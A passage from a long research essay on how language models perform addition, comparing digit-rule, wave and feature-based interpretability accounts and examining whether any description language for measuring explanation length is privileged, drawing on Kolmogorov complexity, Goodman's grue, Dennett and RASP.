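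For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. On one, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". On the other, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". Since 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5, the two paths together determine the answer. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one.

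The last-digit feature also works outside written sums. It was active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

This is a lookup table inside a general procedure. A table of last digits for all 100 pairs of digits takes about 332 bits, while an entropy-coded table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 takes about 74,000 bits. The addition method taught in school also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, so finding lookup features in a model doesn't show that it lacks an algorithm.

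Some intermediate features of this kind are unavoidable in simple networks. A neuron that adds a contribution from each number and fires if the total is positive cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its totals for the first two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for the last two.

The transcoder may also add differently from the model it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that a replacement can match a network's outputs by a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network in which the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of addition feature in single neurons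 of Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder. The features are therefore unlikely to be only a product of Anthropic's method, although this doesn't confirm how they are connected in Claude.

### One neuron in two vocabularies

Consider a neuron that responds equally to every number ending in 6 and to no others. Described by its last digit, it needs one rule. Described exactly by waves, it needs a constant and five waves. With m = n − 6, its response to the number n is

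0.1 + 0.2 cos(2πm/10) + 0.2 cos(4πm/10) + 0.2 cos(6πm/10) + 0.2 cos(8πm/10) + 0.1 cos(πm).

The periods are 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. If we keep only the constant and the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, the total is 0.6 for numbers ending in 6, about 0.22 for those ending in 5 or 7, and at most 0.1 for the rest. This total only approximates the rule, but if the neuron subtracts 0.23 and sets negative values to zero, it responds only to numbers ending in 6. Three waves and a threshold therefore reproduce the rule exactly, apart from the strength of the response.

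As in the small networks, one wave (here of period 10) would be enough in exact arithmetic, but more waves leave a larger margin for error. Waves of periods 5 and 10, each of height 1, total 2 at 6 and 1.12 at its neighbours. Adding a wave of period 2 changes these totals to 3 and 0.12.

| Response to numbers from 0 to 99 | Digit or range rules | Exact sum of waves | Waves needed before a threshold |
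|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 6 | 1 | 5 and a constant | 1 |
| Lies between 90 and 99 | 1 | 45 and a constant | 1 |
| Rises and falls as a cosine of period 10 | 10 | 1 | 1, with no threshold |

In the second row, the threshold version picks out the right numbers but responds more strongly to those in the middle. The first response is short in both vocabularies because the numbers ending in 6 are a shifted copy of the multiples of 10, which form a subgroup modulo 100. By Tao's theorem, no response modulo 59 can be this short in both vocabularies.

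Nikankin and colleagues (2024) plotted what neurons output, after the threshold, while Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted waves to what neurons receive, before it. "Responds to numbers ending in 6" and "adds waves of periods 2, 5 and 10" can therefore both be true of the same neuron. The ablations don't separate the two accounts either, since under both, removing this neuron should reduce accuracy on sums with a 6 in that position.

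### Did they study the same computation?

Only in part, as the table shows.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 | 0 to 99 |
| Tasks | four operations | mainly addition | addition, also in citations and tables |
| What they describe | neurons' outputs | activations and neurons' inputs | features of a replacement model |
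| Layers of neurons studied in GPT-J | 17 to the last | mainly 14 to 27 | not studied |
| Main test | remove neurons | substitute fitted values | suppress or swap features |

In GPT-J, the search for heuristics began at layer 17, while the helix account places the construction of the sum in layers 14 to 18. Many of the rule neurons may therefore be reading out a sum that earlier layers have computed. The prompts also differed, and GPT-J got only 23% of additions right with the larger numbers and bare prompts, but 80.5% with numbers below 100 and added instructions.

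The two descriptions differ in some ways that go beyond vocabulary. Nikankin and colleagues include remainders modulo 7, 11 and 13 in their list of rules, and say they dropped other moduli that no neuron matched. The helix has no component with period 7, so neurons that follow a modulo 7 rule would be evidence of machinery beyond the helix. Anthropic's researchers also found features for numbers beginning with 95. The helix's periodic components cannot isolate these numbers because they all repeat at least once every hundred.

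### Neurons grouped by period

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues connect the two accounts in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026). They looked for the neurons that compute sums in Llama-3.1-8B and found 28 in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on pairs of large numbers.

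Each of the 28 neurons has a simple pattern, as the heuristics account predicts. But the neurons fall into six groups, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds its output to a circle of the same period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs combine into an arrow whose angle gives the sum modulo that period. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as the calculation for numbers ending in 6 suggests.

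Llama's neurons also multiply two totals, so the limit on simple neurons does not apply to them. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, one total depended on the starting point and the other on the number of steps in about 17 of the 28 neurons. These neurons could supply the products that the cosine identity requires and that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. In plain addition, however, both totals depended on both numbers.

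The 2024 observations still hold, but "unordered" no longer describes the neurons that compute the sum in this model. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn the sum into a month or weekday, and a collection of separate rules may still do that. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026) still builds on the older account, asking whether the same neurons handle sums written in symbols, words and code.

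*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes another task in both ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide where a line should break. It represents the counts along a curve, and families of sparse features divide the curve into pieces. A list of the features would look like many separate detectors, although neighbouring ones belong to the same curve.

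Models that represent numbers as waves can still use different algorithms to add them. For "six months after August", Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often answered 14. A small network trained on addition modulo 59 represents numbers on circles with 59 positions, so it gets 11 from 40 + 30 without first computing 70. Llama would presumably need a separate step to get from 70 to 11, and it performed poorly when asked for explicit sums modulo 7, 12 and 24.

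### What a shared measure of length would settle

A rule describing the neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 takes about 12 bits. Describing it with three waves takes 48 bits if each wave has its own phase and height, at 8 bits each, or far fewer if all three waves must peak at the same digit. These differences are tiny compared with the 30,100 bits of corrections that a rule at the 60% threshold may need. Neither group fitted both vocabularies to the same neurons and counted the corrections, which would be a useful comparison.

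Oddly, the published description of addition as heuristics rather than an algorithm is shorter than a table of the outputs, while the description of it as an algorithm is longer. At 12 bits each, the rules for the 2,912 matched addition neurons in Llama take about 35,000 bits, while an entropy-coded table of sums up to 300 + 300 takes about 811,000. The wave fits use 27 numbers for each of 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, or about 991,000 bits, which is 13 times the length of the table for numbers below 100. This comparison is not fair, because the wave fits also specify how strongly each neuron responds. A table of those neurons' inputs would take about 367 million bits.

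Stating a period, a phase and a strength for each of Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons takes about 520 bits, but that covers only one layer. A shared measure could also test whether the thousands of rules in later layers can be described in fewer bits by deriving them from a few periods, or whether most of them have to be listed.

### Longer numbers

No measure of length can predict how a model will handle numbers outside the range studied. The three accounts rest mainly on numbers short enough for the models to read as single tokens, so they provide little evidence about how models carry digits across a long sum. The waves do suggest that Llama might confuse 14 with 114, because every period in the 28 neurons divides 100 and their circles cannot distinguish the two numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied a sum of 14 into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose as well.

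Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested longer numbers by asking Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues found that its activations follow a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry, 1.

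On this account, the model estimates the potential with some noise. An estimate near a whole number can fall on the wrong side of it, which makes the digit wrong by one. The errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the correct digit was often still readable from the activations.

This pattern shortens the description of the errors. If 5% of digits are wrong, recording where the errors occur takes about 0.29 bits per digit when they are scattered at random, and about 0.16 when they all fall within the fifth of cases nearest a boundary. Including the carry potential in the explanation would then be justified, because it helps predict where the model fails. But Qwen3-4B still makes these errors, and an exact carrying algorithm would not. For numbers of this length, the 2024 claim that language models lack a *robust* algorithm therefore holds for this model in either vocabulary.

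## Whether any one language has a better claim than the rest

Digit rules and waves led to the same verdict on ten-digit sums, but other pairs of languages disagree. Parity is much shorter than its lookup table in Python and longer than the table as a list of if-then rules. A network that multiplies looks like noise in one set of waves and like a clock in another. The argument that such verdicts are arbitrary has three premises:

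1. For any network, some universal language has a one-symbol explanation of it.
2. The invariance theorem does not rank universal languages.
3. Nothing else ranks them either.

If all three are true, whoever picks the language also picks the verdict.

The first premise holds because a designer can build a universal machine that prints any chosen object when a program begins with 1. The second holds because the theorem only limits the gap between two languages. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the order of choosing matters. If we fix two machines first, the complexity per symbol on them converges as the sequence gets longer. But the difference "can be literally anything" if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence. People explaining a trained network are in this second position, because the network already exists and has a finite size when they choose a language.

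The argument therefore depends on whether anything besides the theorem can rank languages. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to base a ranking on the machines themselves, the properties that exist in the world, the design of the network, and the needs of the reader.

### Natural machines

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call machines that output a particular object from a one-symbol program a "philosophical nuisance". An engineer would have to know the object beforehand to build one, much as someone might wire a long random number into a processor. They consider a machine natural if it doesn't make intuitively complex strings look simple. As a formal test, they suggest that a natural machine should have a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. A machine with a one-bit program for a random table of 3,481 outputs fails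 this test because its interpreter has to contain the table.

Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that nobody has agreed on the reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. An example shows why the circularity is a serious problem. Take an ordinary universal machine U, and let W be a machine that behaves like U, except that it prints a particular random table whenever U would print the table for addition modulo 59, and vice versa. W has a short program for the random table but needs about 20,477 bits for addition. An interpreter for W on U has to contain the random table, so W fails the test if U is the reference. An interpreter for U on W is exactly as long, so U fails if W is the reference.

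A short self-interpreter, such as the 232-bit one for binary lambda calculus, doesn't give a language a better claim. A construction in Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows why. It uses two rules to turn any universal language into a new one. If a program begins with 1, the new language runs the rest in the old language. If it begins with 0, the new language drops the 0 and starts again. The 0 therefore serves as the new language's one-bit interpreter for itself, even if the old language was W.

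Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor, as a fairly unbiased choice. Someone can invent a language in which the variable j stands for a long random string, but the string reappears in full when a compiler translates the program into assembly. Assembly is still biased, though, because processors have single instructions for some complex operations. Many desktop processors, for example, can carry out a whole round of AES, a standard encryption method, with one instruction. Limiting the choice to machines with few internal states has a similar weakness, since the number of states a task needs depends on how much the machine can do in one step.

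Finally, they point out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing how to encode all other machines as strings of bits. It may be easier to agree on a natural encoding than on a natural machine, but they accept that the core problem remains. Two reasonable-looking encodings can still give very different lengths, as the textbook ways of numbering machines do.

### Waiting for the difference to disappear

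Rathmanner and Hutter give another reply in their defense of *Solomonoff induction*, a method that predicts a sequence by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Different machines give different weights, but Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the predictions stop depending on the machine as the sequence grows.

Sterkenburg gives a bound that shows how long this can take. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, encoding a sequence with the averaged predictions takes at most −log₂ w bits more than encoding it with that hypothesis's own predictions, however long the sequence is. With Python text and an end marker, the rule for addition modulo 59 has a weight of 2⁻⁷², so a predictor that sees the outputs one by one wastes at most 72 bits before learning the rule. On machine W, the rule takes about 20,477 bits, so the bound is no better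 than guessing every output, and the table ends before the guarantee becomes useful.

Even unlimited data might not help. If a computable process generates the sequence, two Solomonoff predictors will agree in the long run with probability 1. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no computer can run the exact method, and that the computable approximations its defenders appeal to do not always converge. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that for any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence it never learns. Each bit of the sequence is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and a simple program can generate the sequence by running the predictor.

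Sterkenburg also questions whether shortness matters to the method. Choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the starting weights of the hypotheses. If the machine's random input comes from a suitable source other than fair coin tosses, the same family of predictors results, but a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone. The guarantees hold because every hypothesis has some weight, and short hypotheses need no special status. Finding a natural machine would therefore not be enough to show that short explanations are more likely to be true.

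One partial remedy is to put background knowledge in front of the data. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine adding all of science, which would make the sequence so long that the choice of machine hardly affected the next prediction. This protects against accidental bias, but someone who chooses the machine afterwards can still design it around the combined text, because that text is finite.

### How hard a computer is to emulate

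Müller tried to define naturalness without a reference machine. He started from the fact that a machine with a memorised table can easily imitate an ordinary machine, but the reverse is hard. If unnatural computers are generally hard to emulate, a random walk from one computer to another should rarely reach them.

The walk starts at some universal computer and feeds it one random bit. That bit affects how the computer treats all later input, so it now counts as a different computer. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that one. For example, suppose a machine prints its memorised table after a 1 and behaves like U after a 0. The walk always takes the 0 and arrives at U. To get back, it would have to read a particular string of about 20,477 bits, which has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁴⁷⁷.

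Müller hoped that each computer would take up a fixed share of a very long walk. He could then have used these shares, which form a *stationary distribution*, to average a string's probability over all computers and get a measure of complexity that favoured no particular machine.

He proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. The proof uses an endless series of machines. Machine number i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it becomes an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it becomes machine number i + 1. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The chance of never leaving is therefore

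1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that enters the series at its first machine has more than a one in four chance of never returning. Because the walk can reach every universal computer from every other, this possibility affects them all, and each computer's long-run share is zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly turns into slightly modified copies of itself.

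His second proof, which explains more, starts by renaming all outputs according to some computable one-to-one rule. Each computer becomes a renamed computer, but the pattern of which computers emulate which stays the same. A stationary distribution over all universal computers would therefore have to give a string the same probability as every string that a renaming can turn it into. There are infinitely many such strings, and infinitely many equal probabilities can add up to no more than 1 only if they are all zero.

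Machine W is a renamed version of U, with two outputs exchanged, so the pattern of emulation can't identify U as the normal machine and W as the strange one. The complexity of the exchange can't either. Measured on U, the exchange is complicated because stating it requires a random table, but on W the random table has a short program and the addition table is the complicated part.

Some smaller classes of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every computer in the class restarts as one favoured computer whenever a certain reset word appears in the input. If the reset word has ten bits, the walk returns to the favoured computer often enough to give it a share of at least 1/1,024. Within such a class, the shares don't depend on where the walk starts. If the class is also closed under flipping every output bit, 10111 and 01000 get the same probability, even if a single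 machine makes one more likely than the other.

However, somebody had to choose the favoured computer and the reset word. Müller also proves that renaming the outputs of any suitable class gives another class that works equally well, so no class is uniquely natural. He expects every other attempt to remove the constants to fail for the same reason. He argues for this broader claim but does not prove it, and the argument applies well beyond his random walk. For example, a physicist recording the state of a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the complexity of the resulting string may depend on that convention.

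### Grue, natural properties and real patterns

Philosophers knew a version of this problem before Kolmogorov complexity existed. In 1955, Nelson Goodman defined a thing as *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for the rest. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but the definition of "green" also needs the date if we start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen".

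The same trick works for addition modulo 59. Suppose we have tested a network only on the 2,950 pairs (a, b) in which a is below 50. Let S be the ordinary sum modulo 59, and let T be the sum plus one, also modulo 59. Let G equal S when a is below 50 and T otherwise, and let B equal T when a is below 50 and S otherwise. S and G both fit every test, but they disagree on all 531 remaining pairs.

| Function | Language with S and T as primitives | Language with G and B as primitives |
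|---|---|---|
| The ordinary sum | `S` (8 bits) | `G if a<50 else B` (128 bits) |
| The grue-like sum | `S if a<50 else T` (128 bits) | `G` (8 bits) |

The two languages are symmetrical, so we can't tell from the lengths alone which rule to expect. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* restates the problem for universal machines, some of which seem natural and others "gruesome". For this small network we can avoid the problem by running it on the other 531 pairs, but running every pair is impossible for a language model that adds numbers of any length.

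Goodman argued that we should prefer words with a record of successful predictions. David Lewis wanted a criterion that depended less on human history. In 1983, he argued that some properties are *natural*, meaning that things which share them really resemble each other. He had noticed that any scientific theory can be made to look simple if we invent a predicate F that applies to things exactly when the theory is true, and then restate the whole theory as "everything is F". This is the logical equivalent of the one-symbol machine. Lewis therefore proposed comparing theories only after writing them in terms of perfectly natural properties.

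If perfectly natural properties exist, they would rank languages, and the third premise would be false. But Lewis took these properties to be roughly those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. A description of a network in those terms would begin with the electrons in a chip, and the same network running the same algorithm on a different chip can have a very different physical description. A defender could reply that a network is a mathematical object and should have mathematical primitives, but this leaves open whether waves, square waves or cosets are the natural ones. Researchers have made progress on that question by removing parts of networks and studying training data. They didn't need a theory of natural properties to do this, and they would still have needed the experiments if they'd had one.

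Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) starts from data instead of properties. He considers images of 900 black or white dots that show a row of vertical bars with different amounts of noise. A *bit map* lists every dot and takes 900 bits. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes a little over 422 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the list of exceptions alone takes 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

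The word "some" causes the difficulty. If the description can be in any language, every image has a one-bit description and pure noise contains a real pattern. If we fix the language, we need a reason for choosing that one. Dennett accepted a related kind of relativity, in which two people could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other less noisy, and both patterns could be real if both people predicted well enough. By this standard, digit rules and waves could both be real patterns in a language model. That seems right for the neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6, but the standard doesn't rank the two languages.

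### Languages modelled on transformers

The primitives could instead come from the design of the network. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation applies a function separately at every position in a sequence, as the layers of neurons do. Another lets each position select positions that meet a condition and average their values, as attention heads do. For example, to reverse a word of n letters, with positions counted from zero, a RASP program makes position i select position n − 1 − i and copy its letter. RASP has no loops that run longer for longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

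In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues used a stricter version called RASP-L, which excludes operations that transformers rarely learn, including most arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Their transformers handled longer inputs for counting, sorting and copying without repeated symbols, which all have short programs, but not for parity, ordinary addition or copying with repeated symbols. The researchers then added markers to the digits in each sum to show which ones belong together. This makes a short program possible, and the transformers then added longer numbers than any in their training. This is stronger evidence than a match across a list of tasks because the researchers changed the length of the program and the result changed too.

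C-RASP is a related language based on counting. A program can count the positions so far that meet a condition and compare the counts, so "there are more ones than zeros" takes a single comparison. No C-RASP program computes parity for inputs of every length. In 2024, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved that, under an idealised training procedure, transformers will generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on if the task has a program in a version of this language. Their experiments with ordinary training largely agreed with this result. In 2025, Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and David Chiang proved that deeper C-RASP programs can do things that shallower ones can't. The theory also predicted how many layers transformers needed to generalise to longer inputs on a family of tasks.

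These results are the best evidence against the third premise, because the languages yielded predictions that could have been wrong. The contrast with Python is clearest for parity, which takes only 64 bits in Python. That length doesn't suggest that transformers will fail to extend it. C-RASP has a better claim than Python for someone who wants to forecast what a transformer will learn.

The advantage doesn't apply to every question. RASP lets a program apply any function to the values at one position in a single step. Once attention has brought a and b together, addition modulo 59 takes one step, but so does a random table of 3,481 answers. Counting RASP steps therefore doesn't measure the complexity of the computation we want to explain. RASP programs also describe what a transformer could easily learn, but a particular network may have learned something else. RASP-L's designers chose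 its operations partly by considering what transformers learn easily, so its success on new tasks is stronger evidence than its fit to familiar ones.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Some researchers hope that only one explanation will match what happens inside the network, which would settle the choice of language. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs.

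They first deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections in turn, and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activity. Each subnetwork had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total across all the subnetworks.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. They then looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches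 with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

The first algorithm uses fewer gates than the second only if NOT gates are counted, in which case it takes four and the second takes five. Otherwise, both take three. The choice between two algorithms that pass the same test in the same network would therefore depend on a decision about what to count.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a subnetwork. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from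 ones, the small final layers alone had 3,209 valid subnetworks.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. XOR is also too small a task for shortness to be useful. Its lookup table takes four bits, while identifying the right one of the 45,543 interpretations would take 15.5 bits. In a network that adds modulo 59, a good explanation can be thousands of bits shorter than the table, so length can rule out many more candidates.

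Still, all these explanations used the same language of logic gates, so agreeing on a language wouldn't have been enough to agree on an explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity can solve the problem, since it seems wrong to dismiss a different algorithm for using one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

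### What the reader has to do

Méloux and colleagues also consider the more practical response that several explanations may be acceptable if each does what its users need. They mention a dispute about a method that controls a network by editing its activations. Critics objected that the edits may work through pathways that are normally inactive, so the explanation could misrepresent the network. Defenders replied that the explanation still lets people predict and control the output. Both sides can be right, because somebody who wants to steer the network needs less from an explanation than somebody who wants to know how the network normally works.

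A language could be justified in the same way, by what it lets its users predict or check. The table applies this standard to four tasks.

| What the reader has to do | Suitable primitives | Sign that they are unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a small network's sums without running it | Python operators | Wrong answers |
| Guarantee a minimum accuracy | The network's arithmetic operations | A guarantee too low to be useful |
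| Predict the effect of removing neurons | Waves and phases | Errors on the wrong sums |
| Forecast whether training will extend to longer inputs | C-RASP operations | Failure on tasks with C-RASP programs |

The last column matters most. None of these signs depends on how many bits the explanation takes, so a language can't pass just because its descriptions are short. Two people who share a task can compare their languages by experiment.

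Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, include practical usefulness in a longer list of *explanatory virtues*, properties they regard as signs of truth. Simplicity is also on the list, and they distinguish three measures of it. *Parsimony* is the number of things an explanation refers to, *conciseness* is its length in bits for someone with certain background knowledge, and the third is Kolmogorov complexity. They warn that these measures can rank explanations differently and consider it an open question which one is right.

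For example, we can explain a neuron that fires on French nouns with the label "French nouns" or with a lookup table of 1,000 words. The label is more parsimonious because it refers to one category instead of 1,000 separate words. It is also more concise for readers who know French, but less concise than the table if we include the label's definition.

The list also includes a virtue from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. Replacing 59 with 58 in the rule `(a+b)%59` makes 1,770 of the 3,481 answers wrong, so nobody can adjust the rule slightly to fit one awkward result. A lookup table is easy to vary, because anyone can change one entry without affecting the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula doesn't fully capture this difference. It takes the logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to the data and subtracts the explanation's complexity.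 An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise the result. Changing one entry of a correct table lowers the result, so the table also passes this test. The formula is a two-part length with the sign reversed, so using it also requires choosing a language.

Two of their other virtues depend less on the choice of language. *Fruitfulness* is an explanation's success with data that were unavailable when someone proposed it, and *unification* is its ability to connect observations that seem separate. The doubled phases in networks that add modulo 59 proved fruitful, since other researchers later found them at modulus 23.

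People mostly ask whether a network has memorised its answers because they want to know how it will behave on inputs outside its training data, and some languages have predicted that better than others. The question already has a purpose, which answers the strongest objection to a standard based on purpose, that whether a network has memorised shouldn't depend on who is asking. The third premise is therefore false once a purpose is stated, although nobody has found a ranking of languages that works for every purpose. A person who has already seen which explanation comes out shortest can still cheat by choosing a purpose that favours it, just as a person who has already seen the data can assign the data a one-bit codeword.

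## Comparisons that hold across languages

People who can't agree on a purpose may still want to know whether a network has memorised its answers. If no description language is better justified than the others, they can limit how one is chosen or look for comparisons in which the choice matters less. Six rules help with this, though none removes the choice completely.

### Choose the language before seeing the network

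The simplest precaution is to fix the language before looking at the network and to count the full definition of every primitive added later. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that someone who chooses the universal language after the hypotheses are fixed can make any finite set of them rank by length in any order.

If an analyst adds a primitive `T` for 3,481 random outputs that a network has memorised, using it takes 8 bits but defining it takes another 20,477, so the total is slightly longer than the lookup table. A primitive for a rule costs much less. The Python definition `f=lambda a,b:(a+b)%59` takes 168 bits, or 176 with one use of the name `f`. (Several explanations can share this cost, as they can share a dictionary of directions.)

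The same accounting applies when people try many languages and report the best result. Grünwald considers nine codes, each suited to a coin with a different bias. A sender may use whichever code gives the shortest message, as long as the message begins by identifying that code, which takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. Similarly, a research group that lists 1,000 languages in advance can use the best one by adding about 10 bits, which hardly matters when the margin is 20,000 bits.

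Published comparisons don't always count all the bits in a description. Abudy and colleagues started their searches from networks that already predicted strings from six small formal languages perfectly. The searches could use standard activation functions such as ReLU and special functions taken from those networks. The encoding includes the bits that name a unit's function, but not the bits that define it. The 327-bit network they report for matching two kinds of brackets may therefore rely on functions whose definitions weren't counted, chosen by somebody who already knew a solution.

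The rule fails if the person who chooses the language has seen the training data. Someone who knows that a network will train on a random table can make that table a one-bit primitive beforehand. If the network then memorises the table, its behaviour has a one-bit explanation in a language fixed in advance. This short explanation is strong evidence that the network learned the table, because the network would almost never produce those outputs by luck, but it isn't evidence of a general algorithm. To provide that evidence, the language must also be independent of the training data, which is hard to arrange for modular addition because the task is so well known.

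Restricted languages may have no short way to define a missing primitive. If we use if-then rules, for example, defining parity as a new primitive takes as many bits as writing it out, so a network that computed parity by a simple method would look as if it had memorised its outputs.

Even in a universal language, researchers can freely choose the starting primitives. One group may include cosines because cosines helped predict how earlier networks behave, while another group following the same rule may never have thought of them.

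### Ask several languages

We could also measure explanations in several languages and report a comparison only where all of them agree. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) takes this approach to causal models, where two measures of simplicity conflict. It rules out a model only if a rival is strictly simpler on one measure and at least as simple on the other. *A simple model of scientific progress* (2016) adds that when two measures agree within their errors, there is no point in arguing about which is better.

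The table applies this to two explanations of the outputs of addition modulo 59. The sum rule adds the two numbers and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. The wave rule scores every candidate answer with the clock formula, at frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and picks the answer with the highest score.

| Language | Sum rule, bits | Wave rule, bits | Lookup table, bits | Order, shortest first |
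|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python with its mathematics library | 64 | 600 | 20,477 | sum, wave, table |
| Arithmetic on single numbers, without loops | 83 | about 24,600 | 20,477 | sum, table, wave |
| Arithmetic on whole arrays of numbers | 91 | about 3,900 | 20,477 | sum, wave, table |

In a language without loops, the wave rule has to calculate 59 scores separately. This takes 909 operations at about 23 bits each, plus 3,776 bits for a stored list of sines and cosines. When one operation can multiply whole arrays, nine operations are enough, and the stored list makes up nearly all of the length.

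The sum rule is much shorter than the lookup table in all three languages, so we can report that result. Whether the wave rule is shorter than the table depends on the language, so we can't report either one as shorter.

Whoever chooses the panel can influence both results. Without the second language, the wave rule would pass unanimously. Filling the panel with similar languages, such as Python and Lisp, would also make agreement easy, since both have loops and a built-in remainder. A critic could add a machine that swaps the program for the addition table with the program for a random table. The sum rule would take about 20,477 bits on that machine, and no comparison would ever hold across the whole panel.

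*Parsimonious Inference* (2021) suggests giving less weight to interpreters that take many bits to write in a common language. The rigged machine would then get almost no weight, but the paper concedes that this only moves the problem to another level, because somebody still has to choose the common language.

A panel can also include only those languages that people have thought of. *A simple model of scientific progress* treats this as a limit of our knowledge, not a bias. But if a network uses concepts that have no names, every language on the panel could miss the same short explanation.

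An explanation can also be shorter in all the languages compared and still describe the wrong mechanism. The sum rule is shorter than the wave rule in all three languages, but the small transformers that researchers have trained on this task use waves.

### Subtract what two descriptions share

The first row of the table leaves out the Python interpreter. If the interpreter takes 200,000 bits, including it lengthens both rules equally, so the difference between them stays at 536 bits. Ratios are less stable, since the wave rule is 9.4 times as long as the sum rule without the interpreter but only 1.003 times as long with it.

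If only one explanation uses a primitive, the length of the primitive's definition does not cancel in the subtraction. In a version of Python without cosines, the 904-bit definition from the ledger would raise the difference to about 1,440 bits. Changing the language can also alter the difference by as much as the two translation constants combined, just as it can alter a margin.

We can also compare two networks in the same description language. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, did this with two small LSTMs, a type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory. The task was to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's. They built one network by hand, and it works for strings of any length. The other was trained, and was the best result from 3,360 training configurations.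 It saw at most 21 a's in training and first failed at 73 a's.

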